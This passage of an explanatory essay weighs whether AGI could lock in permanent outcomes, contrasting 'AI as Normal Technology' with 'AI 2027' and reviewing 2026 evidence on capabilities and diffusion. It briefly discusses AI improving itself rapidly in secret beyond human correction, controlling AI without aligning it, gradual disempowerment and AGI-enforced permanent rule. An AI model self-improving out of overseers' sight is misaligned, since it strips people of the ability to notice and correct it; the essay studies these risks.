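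No society has used AGI, so forecasts of permanence must rely on arguments about mechanisms, and people have a poor record of listing every way a complicated system can fail. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he named lock-in as a weak point in his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but its conclusion can't be tested against a real example either.

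Ignoring the possibility would still be unsafe. A regime that lasted 300 years would be temporary by these standards, but most people born under it would die before it ended.

### Slow diffusion and resilience

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that society will change fast enough for anyone to seize such control. In slides based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of AI methods from the innovation that turns them into products and from their diffusion through society. He stresses the big gap between models and products. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to rearrange their factories around them.

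Slow diffusion would preserve option value by giving people time to discover harm before a technology became hard to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to build resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it. In the example of the six problems, this means raising the repair capacity above 12. They worry that attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted actors would concentrate power and create single points of failure. If they are right, a policy meant to prevent one permanent outcome could make another more likely.

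*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people could control AI safely without aligning it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

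The two groups nevertheless found 11 points of agreement. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, they define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top human experts, and that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

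Their main disagreement is therefore about whether strong AGI is coming soon and what limits progress towards it. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI can do AI research by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world. This disagreement also affects how permanent the results might be, because people can correct an AI that has to learn slowly in public, but may not find out in time if it improves quickly and in secret. Both sides agree that a secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous, and want governments to watch for one.

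### A year of progress since the joint statement

Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that forecast proved wrong within about six months. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

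They also thought that AI would not be able to work alone for long periods until strong AGI arrived. By November, the evaluator METR had found that public models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026).

The forecasts in *AI 2027* have been revised accordingly. In the joint statement, three of the paper's writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their typical dates for strong AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

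These results count against the idea that strong AGI must be far away, but they are much weaker evidence about diffusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and no model did any task to the standard the group expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). In *AI in Science* (September 2026), a survey of American and British scientists by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of bottleneck, in which ideas arrive faster than people can test them.

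Narayanan has also suggested a test of his own view. He said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI and Meta now sell or offer assistants that act on people's behalf. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's in about six weeks, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). People are clearly willing to adopt such assistants quickly, but the number of users doesn't measure whether the assistants are reliable enough to pass Narayanan's test.

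Slow diffusion protects against some routes to permanence more than others. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to take over work throughout the economy, so if companies take decades to adopt it, voters have decades to respond. A government that wanted an AGI to enforce its constitution would mainly need to equip its army and police, not hospitals, shops and schools. Both sides of the joint statement agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decisions. Whether governments respect that limit would be a better early warning of permanent rule than how many people use AI assistants for shopping.
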